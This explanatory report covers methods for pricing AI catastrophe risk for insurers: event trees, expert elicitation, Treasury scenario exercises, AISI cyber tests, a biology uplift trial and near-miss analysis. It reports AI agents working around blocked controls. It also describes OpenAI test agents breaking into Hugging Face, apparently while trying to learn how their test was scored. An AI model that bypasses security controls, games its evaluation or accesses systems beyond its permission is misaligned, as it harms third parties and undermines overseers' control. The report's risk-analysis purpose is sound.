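The British security think tank RUSI concluded that insurance was not fuelling ransomware by encouraging victims to pay, but that insurers had not made their customers more disciplined about paying (*No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom*, 2023). It saw growing evidence that insurance was raising security standards, especially at smaller companies. Meurs's payment rates are hard to reconcile with the claim that insured victims are no more likely to pay, unless company size or some other difference explains them.

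The timing in Meurs's study suggests how both findings might be partly right. A criminal who discovers the policy after breaking in did not choose the victim because of it. But if more companies buy cover, the average attack becomes more profitable, which could draw in more attackers even if none of them know who is insured. An insurer that bases its prices on years when few companies had cover could then underestimate both the number of attacks and the size of claims.

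This applies mainly to AI misuse for profit, because someone who uses AI to cause as much destruction as possible gains nothing from the victim's insurance.

### AI agents that look for another route

AI agents can also adapt to obstacles without anyone intending harm. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. If a security control blocks one action, the agent may try another. Suppose an agent causes a loss in 2% of its tasks by taking one unsafe shortcut, and the developer blocks that shortcut. A loss model that gives each route a fixed failure rate would predict no further losses. But if the agent causes a loss by another route in half of the tasks where it would have used the shortcut, the loss rate falls only to 1%.

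An insurer should model this differently from target substitution by criminals, which it resembles. A criminal chooses victims for what they can pay, while an agent may damage whichever system lies between it and its goal. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was not after a ransom. The number of such failures depends mainly on how many tasks companies give to agents and how often the agents meet obstacles. Making crime less profitable or threatening prison will not reduce it. Many copies of one model may also find the same way around a new control at about the same time, whereas separate criminals have to discover it or learn it from one another.

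If a criminal directs the agent, the event is misuse and both kinds of adaptation occur together. The criminal picks a profitable victim, and the agent keeps trying routes until one works. Arresting the criminal stops the attack but does not stop agents from taking unsafe routes during legitimate work.

Modelers can calibrate against AI agents in a way they can't with terrorist cells. A developer can test the same agent against a new control thousands of times and count how often the agent gets around it.

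## Building probabilities from scenarios and expert judgement

When there are too few past catastrophes to estimate a probability from, an insurer can describe a possible catastrophe, split it into steps and ask experts how likely each step is. It can then use an event tree to combine their answers into a probability for the whole event.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an insurer worries that criminals will use an AI system to sabotage a software supplier. It expects 20 serious attempts a year. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the AI system's safeguards, break into the supplier, insert damaging code into an update, and hit enough customers to cause $1 billion of insured losses. Experts estimate that an attacker who reaches any step has a 0.1 chance of completing it. The chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. With 20 attempts a year, the insurer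 would expect 0.002 catastrophes a year, or one every 500 years on average.

Splitting an attempt into four steps means nobody has to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance directly. Security specialists instead estimate the chance of each step, which is around 1 in 10, and they have seen many events that common. But their errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the chance of each step could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, the chance that a whole attempt succeeds could be anywhere from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 123, a ten-thousandfold range. At about 20 attempts a year, the insurer would face a catastrophe every 62,000 years on the lowest estimate and every six years on the highest.

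The spread is that wide only if the experts make the same mistake at every step, such as underrating attackers. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% interval for the product spans a factor of about 100, assuming each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale.

Multiplying the central estimates can also give too low a price, because expected claims depend on the average chance of success. If the insurer thinks it equally likely that each of the four steps has a 0.03 chance or that each has a 0.3 chance, that average is 0.4%, about 40 times the original 1 in 10,000.

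### When the same attackers pass every step

The calculation also goes wrong if experts answer a slightly different question. An expert asked how hard it is to break into a supplier may think of attackers in general. The probability in the tree should be the chance of success for attackers who have already beaten the AI system's safeguards, and they are probably more skilled than average.

Suppose one attacker in ten is competent and has a 0.9 chance of passing each step. The other nine each have a chance of about 0.011, so the average across all attackers is still 0.1 at every step. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all four steps is about 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, because the incompetent attackers add almost nothing.

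| Step | Average chance across all attackers | Chance for those who passed the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| Break into the supplier | 10% | 81% |
| Alter the update | 10% | 90% |
| Cause $1 billion of losses | 10% | 90% |
| All four | 0.01% | 6.6% |

Most of the incompetent attackers drop out at the first step, so 90% of those who remain are competent. An event tree that uses the figures in the right-hand column gives the correct answer. If it uses the averages instead, the answer is 656 times too low, and the insurer would expect a catastrophe every 500 years when the true rate was more than one a year.

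Safeguards against accidents can also fail together. A company that ignores worrying test results before it releases an AI system may also ignore alarms afterwards, so a tree that treats these failures as independent will understate the risk. Dependence can also lower the risk, as when an intruder's speed helps at one step but attracts attention at the next. Because attackers choose their path to suit the defences, a tree's probabilities hold only for the defences the experts had in mind.

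### Weighting experts by their record

Experts will disagree about the steps, and the insurer has to combine their answers. The simplest way is to average them. Cooke's method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

Analysts ask each expert a set of seed questions whose answers only the analysts know. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below the ranges, 45% between the bottom of the range and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above.

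The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose stated percentages are right would get results at least this far from that pattern. With *q* seed questions, observed shares *s* and expected shares *p*, analysts calculate 2*q* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*) and look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. They also calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and analysts can set it to zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen threshold.

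Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's ranges contain eight of the true values, four on each side of the median, with one miss above and one below. This gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's ranges contain only four, with three misses above and three below, which gives a score of 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 400 times the weight of the second.

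There is some evidence that the test detects real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical college with their students, and that the teachers scored significantly better on technical questions for both calibration and information. Cooke and Goossens also compared Cooke's weights with equal weights, and with relying on the single best expert, across 45 studies. The paper's two objections to this comparison are that it used the same scores that Cooke's method uses to set the weights, which may have favoured the method, and that it scored the results on the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

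Abigail Colson and Cooke responded to the second objection in a 2017 paper on cross-validation. They used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. They won because they produced much narrower ranges, although equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions. An insurer might reasonably prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow could leave it short of capital, while one that is too wide would lose it some business.

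Ten questions are also a small test of experts' calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that analysts would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. Weighting experts equally avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a test.

The questions may also overlap. Misjudging the growth of ransomware could cause an expert to get five questions wrong, and the usual score would count these as five separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. If the ten answers in the example carried only as much information as four independent ones, the second expert's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.11, and the first expert would get about nine times the second's weight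 instead of more than 400 times.

### From seed questions to unprecedented events

Researchers have used Cooke's method for events without a precedent. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), analysts tested food experts with seed questions about past changes in food prices, then asked them how prices would change if Britain left the European Union in various ways. Both sets of questions were about food prices, so it was reasonable to expect some of the experts' skill to carry over. But past prices could not show whether the experts understood how a new border would affect trade. Britain could also leave in only one way, so nobody can ever check the forecasts for the other scenarios.

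An insurer could similarly test experts on past cyberattacks before asking them about AI catastrophes. A good score would be a reason to trust their ranges for ordinary quantities, such as how long companies take to recover from an outage, but a much weaker reason to trust their small probabilities. A seed question tests whether an expert's 5% and 95% points are in the right place, and an expert could pass every time while confusing a 1-in-1,000 event with a 1-in-100 event. Testing such small probabilities directly would take hundreds of forecasts about unrelated events, for the same reason that a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence of how often catastrophes happen.

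Event trees make seed questions more useful because some of the steps are common. Companies hire security testers to try to break into their systems, so analysts can ask experts how often testers succeed and check the answers against records. They could do the same for pairs of steps by asking how many of the testers who got in also reached a critical system. The final step of the hypothetical attack, in which one update causes $1 billion of losses, has too few precedents to check experts' answers this way.

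### AI risk models built on expert estimates

Several groups have used expert judgement in models of AI misuse. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used estimates from 11 specialists in AI and cybersecurity, out of 20 invited. The specialists estimated how much a language model would raise a cybercrime group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware, given the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. They estimated an increase of 5–10% for models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected a model that could solve the hardest exercises to help significantly more.

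The researchers fitted a curve to the estimates, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but an insurer should also consider the disagreement itself. If ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the dissenter. A narrow confidence interval around the average would not show that the experts were right, since people who read the same research can make the same mistake.

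*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure. Experts use a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate each parameter of a risk model for AI systems of different levels of ability. To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a best guess, a range, and a degree of confidence in that range. The ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty about the parameters, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong steps.

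The same experts estimate every parameter in a model, because estimating one helps them estimate the others. They know what an attacker has already achieved, which should help them make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. But their errors are also more likely to be correlated. An expert who underrates attackers at one step will probably underrate them at the next, so the uncertainty in the result may be closer to the ten-thousandfold spread than to the hundredfold one.

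*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to cybercrime. It starts with a baseline for attacks without AI, then separately estimates how far AI raises their success, their volume and the range of targets. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it. A computer draws a value for each factor from its estimated range, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution. The paper also compares human estimates with language models' estimates. Agreement between the two would only weakly support either, because language models learn from text that human experts write.

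One of the paper's main results is the proportionate increase in expected harm. An error in the baseline cancels out of this ratio only if it affects the estimates with and without AI equally. In the earlier example, suppose AI doubles the share of competent attackers from one in ten to two in ten. The true chance of success doubles, from 6.6% to 13%. But the average chance at each step rises from 0.1 to 0.19, so a model that treats the steps as independent would show a thirteenfold increase, from 0.01% to 0.13%. That would exaggerate the effect of AI and still put the risk about 100 times too low. A Bayesian network can avoid this if it includes the attacker's competence as a factor that affects every step.

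An insurer also needs the baseline probability of a catastrophic attack, because a ratio gives only the change from it. A 5–10% increase in the chance of success is small compared with the uncertainty about that baseline.

### The US Treasury's scenario exercise

Event trees and elicited parameters help only with catastrophes that someone has thought of. The US Treasury already invents a new hypothetical terrorist attack each year and asks insurers to estimate its cost, as part of the annual data collection for the federal programme that shares large terrorism losses with them (Federal Register, 2026).

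One of these attacks was a radiological bomb in Atlanta. In the scenario, a car containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137 explodes at a specified street corner at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The wind carries the radioactive material about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, but not how likely the attack was.

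The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) includes a scenario closer to an AI catastrophe. In it, terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The blast hits 11 data centres and an electricity substation. At the same time, malware disables a large cloud provider. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, a quarter after 36 hours, a quarter after three days and the rest after a week, so the average outage lasts just over three days. Insurers must report their estimated property and injury losses separately from their cyber losses, and show how much policyholders, reinsurers and the government would pay.

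The Treasury fixes the length of the outage and rules out certain exclusions, which removes many of the questions on which insurers might disagree. Insurers mostly have to work out their exposure, meaning which customers depend on the cloud provider and what their policies cover. They could do the same for a foundation model. The total would need careful interpretation, because each insurer chooses the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most. The sum of their answers is therefore an upper limit and may be far more than any one provider's failure would cost.

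The loss estimates also depend on policy wording. In its 2024 report on the programme, the U.S. Treasury noted that many insurers exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses, except for injuries to workers, which state law requires them to cover. An earlier scenario combined conventional and unconventional attacks on San Francisco. The larger ordinary insurers reported bigger losses from the conventional attack, while captives, which companies set up to insure themselves, reported bigger losses from the unconventional one. An insurer that excludes AI could likewise report a small loss from an AI catastrophe that did enormous damage to the economy.

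A single scenario is a poor guide to a whole class of attacks because losses depend heavily on the city and the weapon. Insurance Journal (2006) reported a modelled loss of $446.5 billion from a medium-sized chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York. That was about 16 times the modelled loss from such an attack on Des Moines, Iowa ($27.3 billion), and almost 40 times the loss from a truck bomb in New York ($11.8 billion).

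The U.S. Treasury and others use such scenarios to plan. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), from Congress's audit office, used three years of these scenarios to show how policyholders, insurers and the government would share losses. The Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) also models cyber events, including ransomware attacks on an email provider and on a computer operating system. These exercises don't test whether insurers' estimates are accurate, because none of the hypothetical attacks has happened.

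### Dark speculation

The Treasury's exercise is the precedent for a proposal by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that the hardest part of assessing AI risk is listing the possible catastrophes before assigning probabilities to them, because many are left out. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on experience tend to assume that nothing worse than the past can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

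The proposed process moves events from the unimagined group into the imagined one. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of government, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and where someone could have stopped it. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds their answers to its estimate of the total risk, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

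Carpenter and colleagues describe the losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. If catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and *N*(*t*) have happened by time *t*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

where each *Z* is the cost of one catastrophe. If the average cost is ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. (Their full model also includes small, continuous losses, which the speculation process ignores.) For observed events, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the estimated cost is the average of the past costs. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers. Adding the expected losses from observed and imagined events gives what Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate.

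The table shows how this works with invented figures.

| Event | Status | Rate per year | Average cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage at a supplier | Observed | 0.2 | $1bn | $200m |
| Faulty update to a foundation model | Imagined | 0.01 | $20bn | $200m |
| Self-spreading AI attack | Imagined | 0.002 | $100bn | $200m |

The process-knowable risk estimate is $600 million a year, of which $400 million comes from imagined events. Carpenter and colleagues compare it with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and so counts only a fraction π of the risk from imagined events. If π is a quarter, this analyst adds $100 million for imagined events to the other $200 million, for a total of $300 million. This total differs from the process-knowable estimate by (π − 1) × $400 million, or −$300 million.

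The imagined events matter even more for capital. If each event always costs its average amount, the variance of the annual loss is the sum of λξ² over the events. The two imagined events account for two-thirds of the expected loss but 99% of the variance. Leaving them out would cut the standard deviation from $4.9 billion to about $450 million.

### What the model assumes

Carpenter and colleagues present their results as mathematics and report no empirical test. How convincing each result is depends on the assumption behind it.

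| Result | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An analyst who ignores imagined events gets a lower total | Arithmetic, if the imagined losses are above zero |
| That lower total is further from the truth | An assumption that the underwriters' errors average zero |
| Speculation helps most in the early rounds | An assumption about how fast other analysts improve without it |
| Sceptical underwriters correct alarming stories | An assumption that their errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows |
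| There is a best time to stop speculating | A mathematical theorem, if the value of speculating is finite |
| Insurers can put a cost on a written scenario | The Treasury's exercise, though nobody has checked the figures against an actual attack |

The comparison between the two analysts depends mostly on the assumption about underwriters' errors. The paper measures the unspeculative analyst's bias as the distance from the process-knowable estimate, which could itself be wrong. Suppose the underwriters in the example put the rates of both imagined events ten times too high. The true total is then $240 million a year. The speculative estimate of $600 million is $360 million too high, while the unspeculative analyst's estimate of $300 million is only $60 million too high.

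Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call hyperanxiety. An inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban a useful technology. Their main protection is to separate the people who write the scenarios from the people who price them, so that underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. This separation makes sense, but underwriters may still find it hard to assign such a low probability. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler event that includes it, even though added detail can never make a story more probable. Carpenter and colleagues want their scenarios rich in detail, partly to help people find ways of preventing the catastrophe.

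Detail also makes it unclear which risk the underwriters are pricing. The chance of that exact bomb on that Atlanta street corner is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any similar bomb in any city, so somebody has to decide what counts as similar. The formulas average repeated scenarios within a category of risk and add the categories together. If ten teams each describe a faulty update to a foundation model and the underwriters give each version a 0.5% annual chance, averaging them gives 0.5%, while treating them as ten separate categories gives 5%. Averaging two quite different routes to disaster, however, would count only half of their combined risk.

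Underwriters' estimates may not be independent either. AIR Worldwide's *Managing U.S. Terrorism Risk* (2021) advertises that insurers can use AIR's terrorism model to answer the Treasury's request. If many of them do, their estimates will share that model's errors. If any two underwriters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 26%, compared with 68% if the errors were independent.

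Writing more scenarios does not add years of data. For observed events, the variance of the estimated rate is λ/*T*, where λ is the true rate and *T* is the number of years observed, so the variance falls as *T* increases. Carpenter and colleagues apply formulas of the same form to imagined events and add a term for underwriters' errors in estimating costs. But a team that writes 100 scenarios in a month has still observed only one month of events. The scenarios do give the team a longer list of events to examine and perhaps prevent.

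Some parts of the proposal can be tested. An agency could date each scenario and later count how many actual AI incidents resembled one it had already written. After a real outage at a cloud provider or foundation model, insurers could compare their claims with their predictions for a similar scenario. Neither test would show whether a 1-in-500-year estimate was right. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to refute their claim is to try the process and see whether it is useful to managers and policymakers.

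### Events nobody has imagined

The process-knowable risk estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined. There could be many of them, and the estimate does not measure how much risk they add. Carpenter and colleagues warn that speculation could make analysts overconfident, because a team with a long list of scenarios may come to believe that the list is complete.

The method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have failed to see could also give a rough idea of how many scenarios a list is missing. Suppose two teams work separately, one writes 40 scenarios, the other writes 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 50 are perhaps half of all the scenarios that such teams could find. That suggests a total of about 100. The two teams together have found 70, so about 30 are missing. The estimate will be too low if both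 teams have the same blind spots, because it leaves out scenarios that neither could think of. It also doesn't show how likely or costly the missing scenarios are.

Carpenter and colleagues expect blind spots of this kind, because people imagine events that resemble ones they already know and may prefer dramatic stories or risks from their own field. Varied teams would help. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios, though this again relies on the underwriters pricing those scenarios reasonably well.

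The model also treats catastrophes as independent, but a newly discovered weakness could set off several attacks in a row, or a failed power grid could bring down banks and transport. A scenario can describe such a chain, but pricing each event separately and adding up the results will miss it.

Criminals could learn from published scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system acting against its developers' wishes might avoid the harmful actions people had prepared for and choose ones nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private for that reason, but outsiders would then find it harder to check how many real incidents the scenarios had anticipated.

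## What AI tests and incidents can tell an insurer

Testers can measure some steps in an AI catastrophe directly. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, they can build an imitation network and let the model try. This gives better evidence about that step than an expert's guess. But an insurer needs the probability of a loss, and a lot more has to happen before a model's ability to break into a network leads to a claim.

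### From a test score to a loss

For misuse, an insurer can divide the path into six links.

| Link | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the task in a test? | Simulated attacks and other capability tests |
| Access | Can people who would misuse the model obtain it? | Developers' release decisions, thefts and leaks |
| Intent | How many people want to cause this harm? | Crime records and intelligence |
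| Safeguards | How often do they get past the developer's controls? | Attempts by hired testers |
| Real conditions | Does the attempt still work outside the test? | Trials with people, and real incidents |
| Damage | What would insurers owe? | Claims and scenario exercises |

In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups a year want to attack a software supplier. A fifth of them obtain a capable model, and half of those get past its safeguards. The model completes the attack in 30% of simulated attempts, which is the only figure in this example that comes from a capability test. Real defences stop nine out of ten attacks that would have worked in the simulation, and one in 100 of the remaining attacks spreads far enough to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these figures gives 0.003 catastrophes a year, or about one every 330 years.

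Accidents can happen without criminals, so to model them the insurer would replace the number of criminal groups with the number of tasks that companies give to AI agents.

Insurers can have good evidence about the damage link even when they have little about the others. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government run an AI version of the Treasury's annual terrorism exercise, in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The Treasury's exercise is compulsory for all but small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant ones respond. Insurers' answers to an AI version would show what an AI catastrophe might cost, but not how likely it is.

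### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

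With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. In the example above, that range alone moves the estimate from one catastrophe every 1,500 years to one every 150 years.

AISI could narrow the interval by running more attempts. If the model succeeded in 300 out of 1,000, the interval would be 27% to 33%. The insurer would still have to guess how often real defences would stop the attack, because the simulation had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

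The completion rate could also understate the danger to an insurer. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, and a criminal may not need all of them to steal data or interrupt a business. An insurer would learn more if testers recorded which steps would be enough to produce a claim.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Language models score well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models help people in a real laboratory.

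In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 used language models and the internet, and the other 76 people used the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the trial did not test those safeguards.

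The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, and the difference was not significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Few people succeeded in either group, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

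Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The language-model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a significant result on the main outcome would have been.

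The trial also provided a rare check on expert judgement about AI. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, which implies that models would make success 2.25 times as likely. An insurer could use the trial to reject the 27% forecast, which was about five times too high, but not the 12% forecast or the implied effect of the models.

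The models are now more than a year old. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst risk from advanced AI. Later models may help more, and users may get more help with practice, since 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do, would make a real attempt harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but did not control the design.

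The small effect in the biology trial is a poor guide to cyberattacks. People in the trial had to turn a model's advice into skilled manual work, but an AI agent can carry out a network attack itself, so how well the defenders respond matters more.

### The Hugging Face breach as a near miss

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

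The breach is evidence about real conditions because the target was a working company with its own defences. If an insurer had assumed that agents would attack other companies only when told to, it would have to change its model.

To an insurer worried about catastrophes, the breach was a near miss, an event that could have led to a much larger loss. Many companies use models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who secretly altered a popular model might have harmed many of them. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from this near miss, the insurer would need to know how likely the breach was to go that far.

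### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made this kind of calculation for reactors since 1979, when it set up a programme to do so. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, its staff review events at American nuclear plants and rank them by how close they came to damaging a reactor core. Faulty equipment counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

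In 2024, for example, a failed part disabled a backup diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania for 96 days. These generators power the reactors' cooling systems if the grid fails. The NRC listed the fault as a precursor for both of the plant's reactors.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the calculation works. Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, and the grid fails on average three times a century. Each generator has a 2% chance of failing when needed, and operators have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time. If one generator is already broken for 96 days, the chance of core damage in that period is:

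(0.03 × 96/365) × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 16 in a million

With both generators working, it would have been about 0.3 in a million. The fault therefore adds about 15 in a million, well above the threshold.

An analyst can add up these increases and divide by the number of reactor-years to estimate how much such faults contribute to the accident rate. Ten similar faults in 100 reactor-years would contribute about 1.5 accidents per million reactor-years. Without the near misses, the analyst would know only that 100 reactor-years had passed without an accident, which gives a 95% upper bound on the accident rate of about 3 per 100 reactor-years.

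The extra precision comes from the model of the plant. Grid failures and generator tests happen often enough to provide data for most of the model's figures, but the model can still be wrong about failures that happen together. If the second generator had the same defective part as the first, its chance of failing might be 20%, and the estimate would be about ten times too low.

The NRC also benefits from consistent records. It keeps a public database of every precursor since the programme began and publishes results each year, most recently in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

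An AI equivalent would need a count of exposures, consistent reporting and a known path from a near miss to a loss. Insurers are far from having these, as the Hugging Face breach shows. It could count as one event or as hundreds, depending on whether the analyst counts tests or agents. Copies of one model in the same test are not independent, so counting every agent would greatly exaggerate the evidence. It is also unknown how many similar tests ended without a breach, because developers do not report them in a common format.

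The path to a catastrophe is even less certain. The agents might have had to alter a popular model, avoid detection until customers installed it, and then cause losses at many of those customers. As in the earlier event tree, errors in estimating each step would multiply. Nobody has data on these steps comparable to what an engineer gets from testing a generator every month.

### Incidents need a denominator

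*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates AI incidents relative to use, as road-safety statisticians measure deaths per mile driven. AIUC, the AI insurer that led the report, combined public incidents, lawsuits and developers' records of banned accounts and harmful content into an incident index. It built a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

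AIUC removed each data source in turn to check whether one was responsible for the fall, which remained between 69% and 89%. This is good evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but it doesn't show that AI became 80% safer. Public databases rely heavily on press coverage, and journalists may stop reporting AI failures as they become routine. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's records of harmful content grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so records per message fell by only about 12%. AIUC suggests that better detection may have kept the number of recorded cases high.

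Decisions about what to count also affect the trend. AIUC left out OpenAI's mass removal of shared chat links in 2024 because it followed a policy change and was unlike the other cases. The removal would have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Leaving it out was reasonable, but another analyst could have included it and reported a very different trend. The index also counts lawsuits and blocked attempts along with actual harm, so a rise could mean more losses or better prevention.

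Total claims could grow even if the incident rate fell. By AIUC's own figures, recorded incidents almost quadrupled, and AIUC argues in its report that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. An insurer could reasonably charge less for each task an agent performs and still expect to pay more in total.

The right denominator also depends on the loss. It is the number of conversations for a chatbot's occasional mistakes, but closer to the number of updates for a faulty update to a foundation model. A billion extra conversations with the same model would provide a lot of evidence about ordinary mistakes but hardly any about how often the developer releases a harmful update.

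Better reporting would help with both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends recording which model was involved, whether it was being tested or in use, why it failed and how much the failure cost. The report supports compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system for other incidents, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. It argues that developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations. It also cites evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Even honest companies will miss some failures, because an agent can produce plausible but wrong answers without any sign of a fault.

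### Pricing from performance tests

The same report proposes that insurers use tests to set prices before they have enough claims. Its contributors include Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and employees of several insurers, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. The proposed formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

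Testers estimate the probability of failure by giving an agent realistic work and counting its failures. They estimate severity from past costs and red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make the system do harm. Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The system factor adjusts for safeguards, the sector factor adjusts for the type of business, and the accumulation loading covers losses that hit many customers at once.

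Suppose a bank's customer-service agent makes 5 costly mistakes in 10,000 simulated conversations. If each mistake costs $2,000 and the bank expects a million conversations a year, the expected loss is $1 million. An underwriter might multiply that by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.5 for financial services and 1.2 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium would be $1.8 million. Because the test found only five mistakes, the 95% interval for the expected loss is wide, from about $320,000 to $2.3 million. More testing could narrow it.

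This method has advantages over waiting for claims. Two companies may build agents on the same foundation model but add very different safeguards, and a test can detect the difference. Tests also measure the current system, while claims data describe older ones. Nuclear insurers have long used inspections in a similar way, varying premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* offers some support for pricing agents individually. It uses records of AI agents' actions to set prices for one type of customer, after calibrating the method on the other types. For financial customers, the hardest group, this reduced the average pricing error by 68.9% compared with a flat price. But the losses in this comparison came from scenarios, so the result shows only that the records help predict the paper's own loss estimates, which may be wrong.

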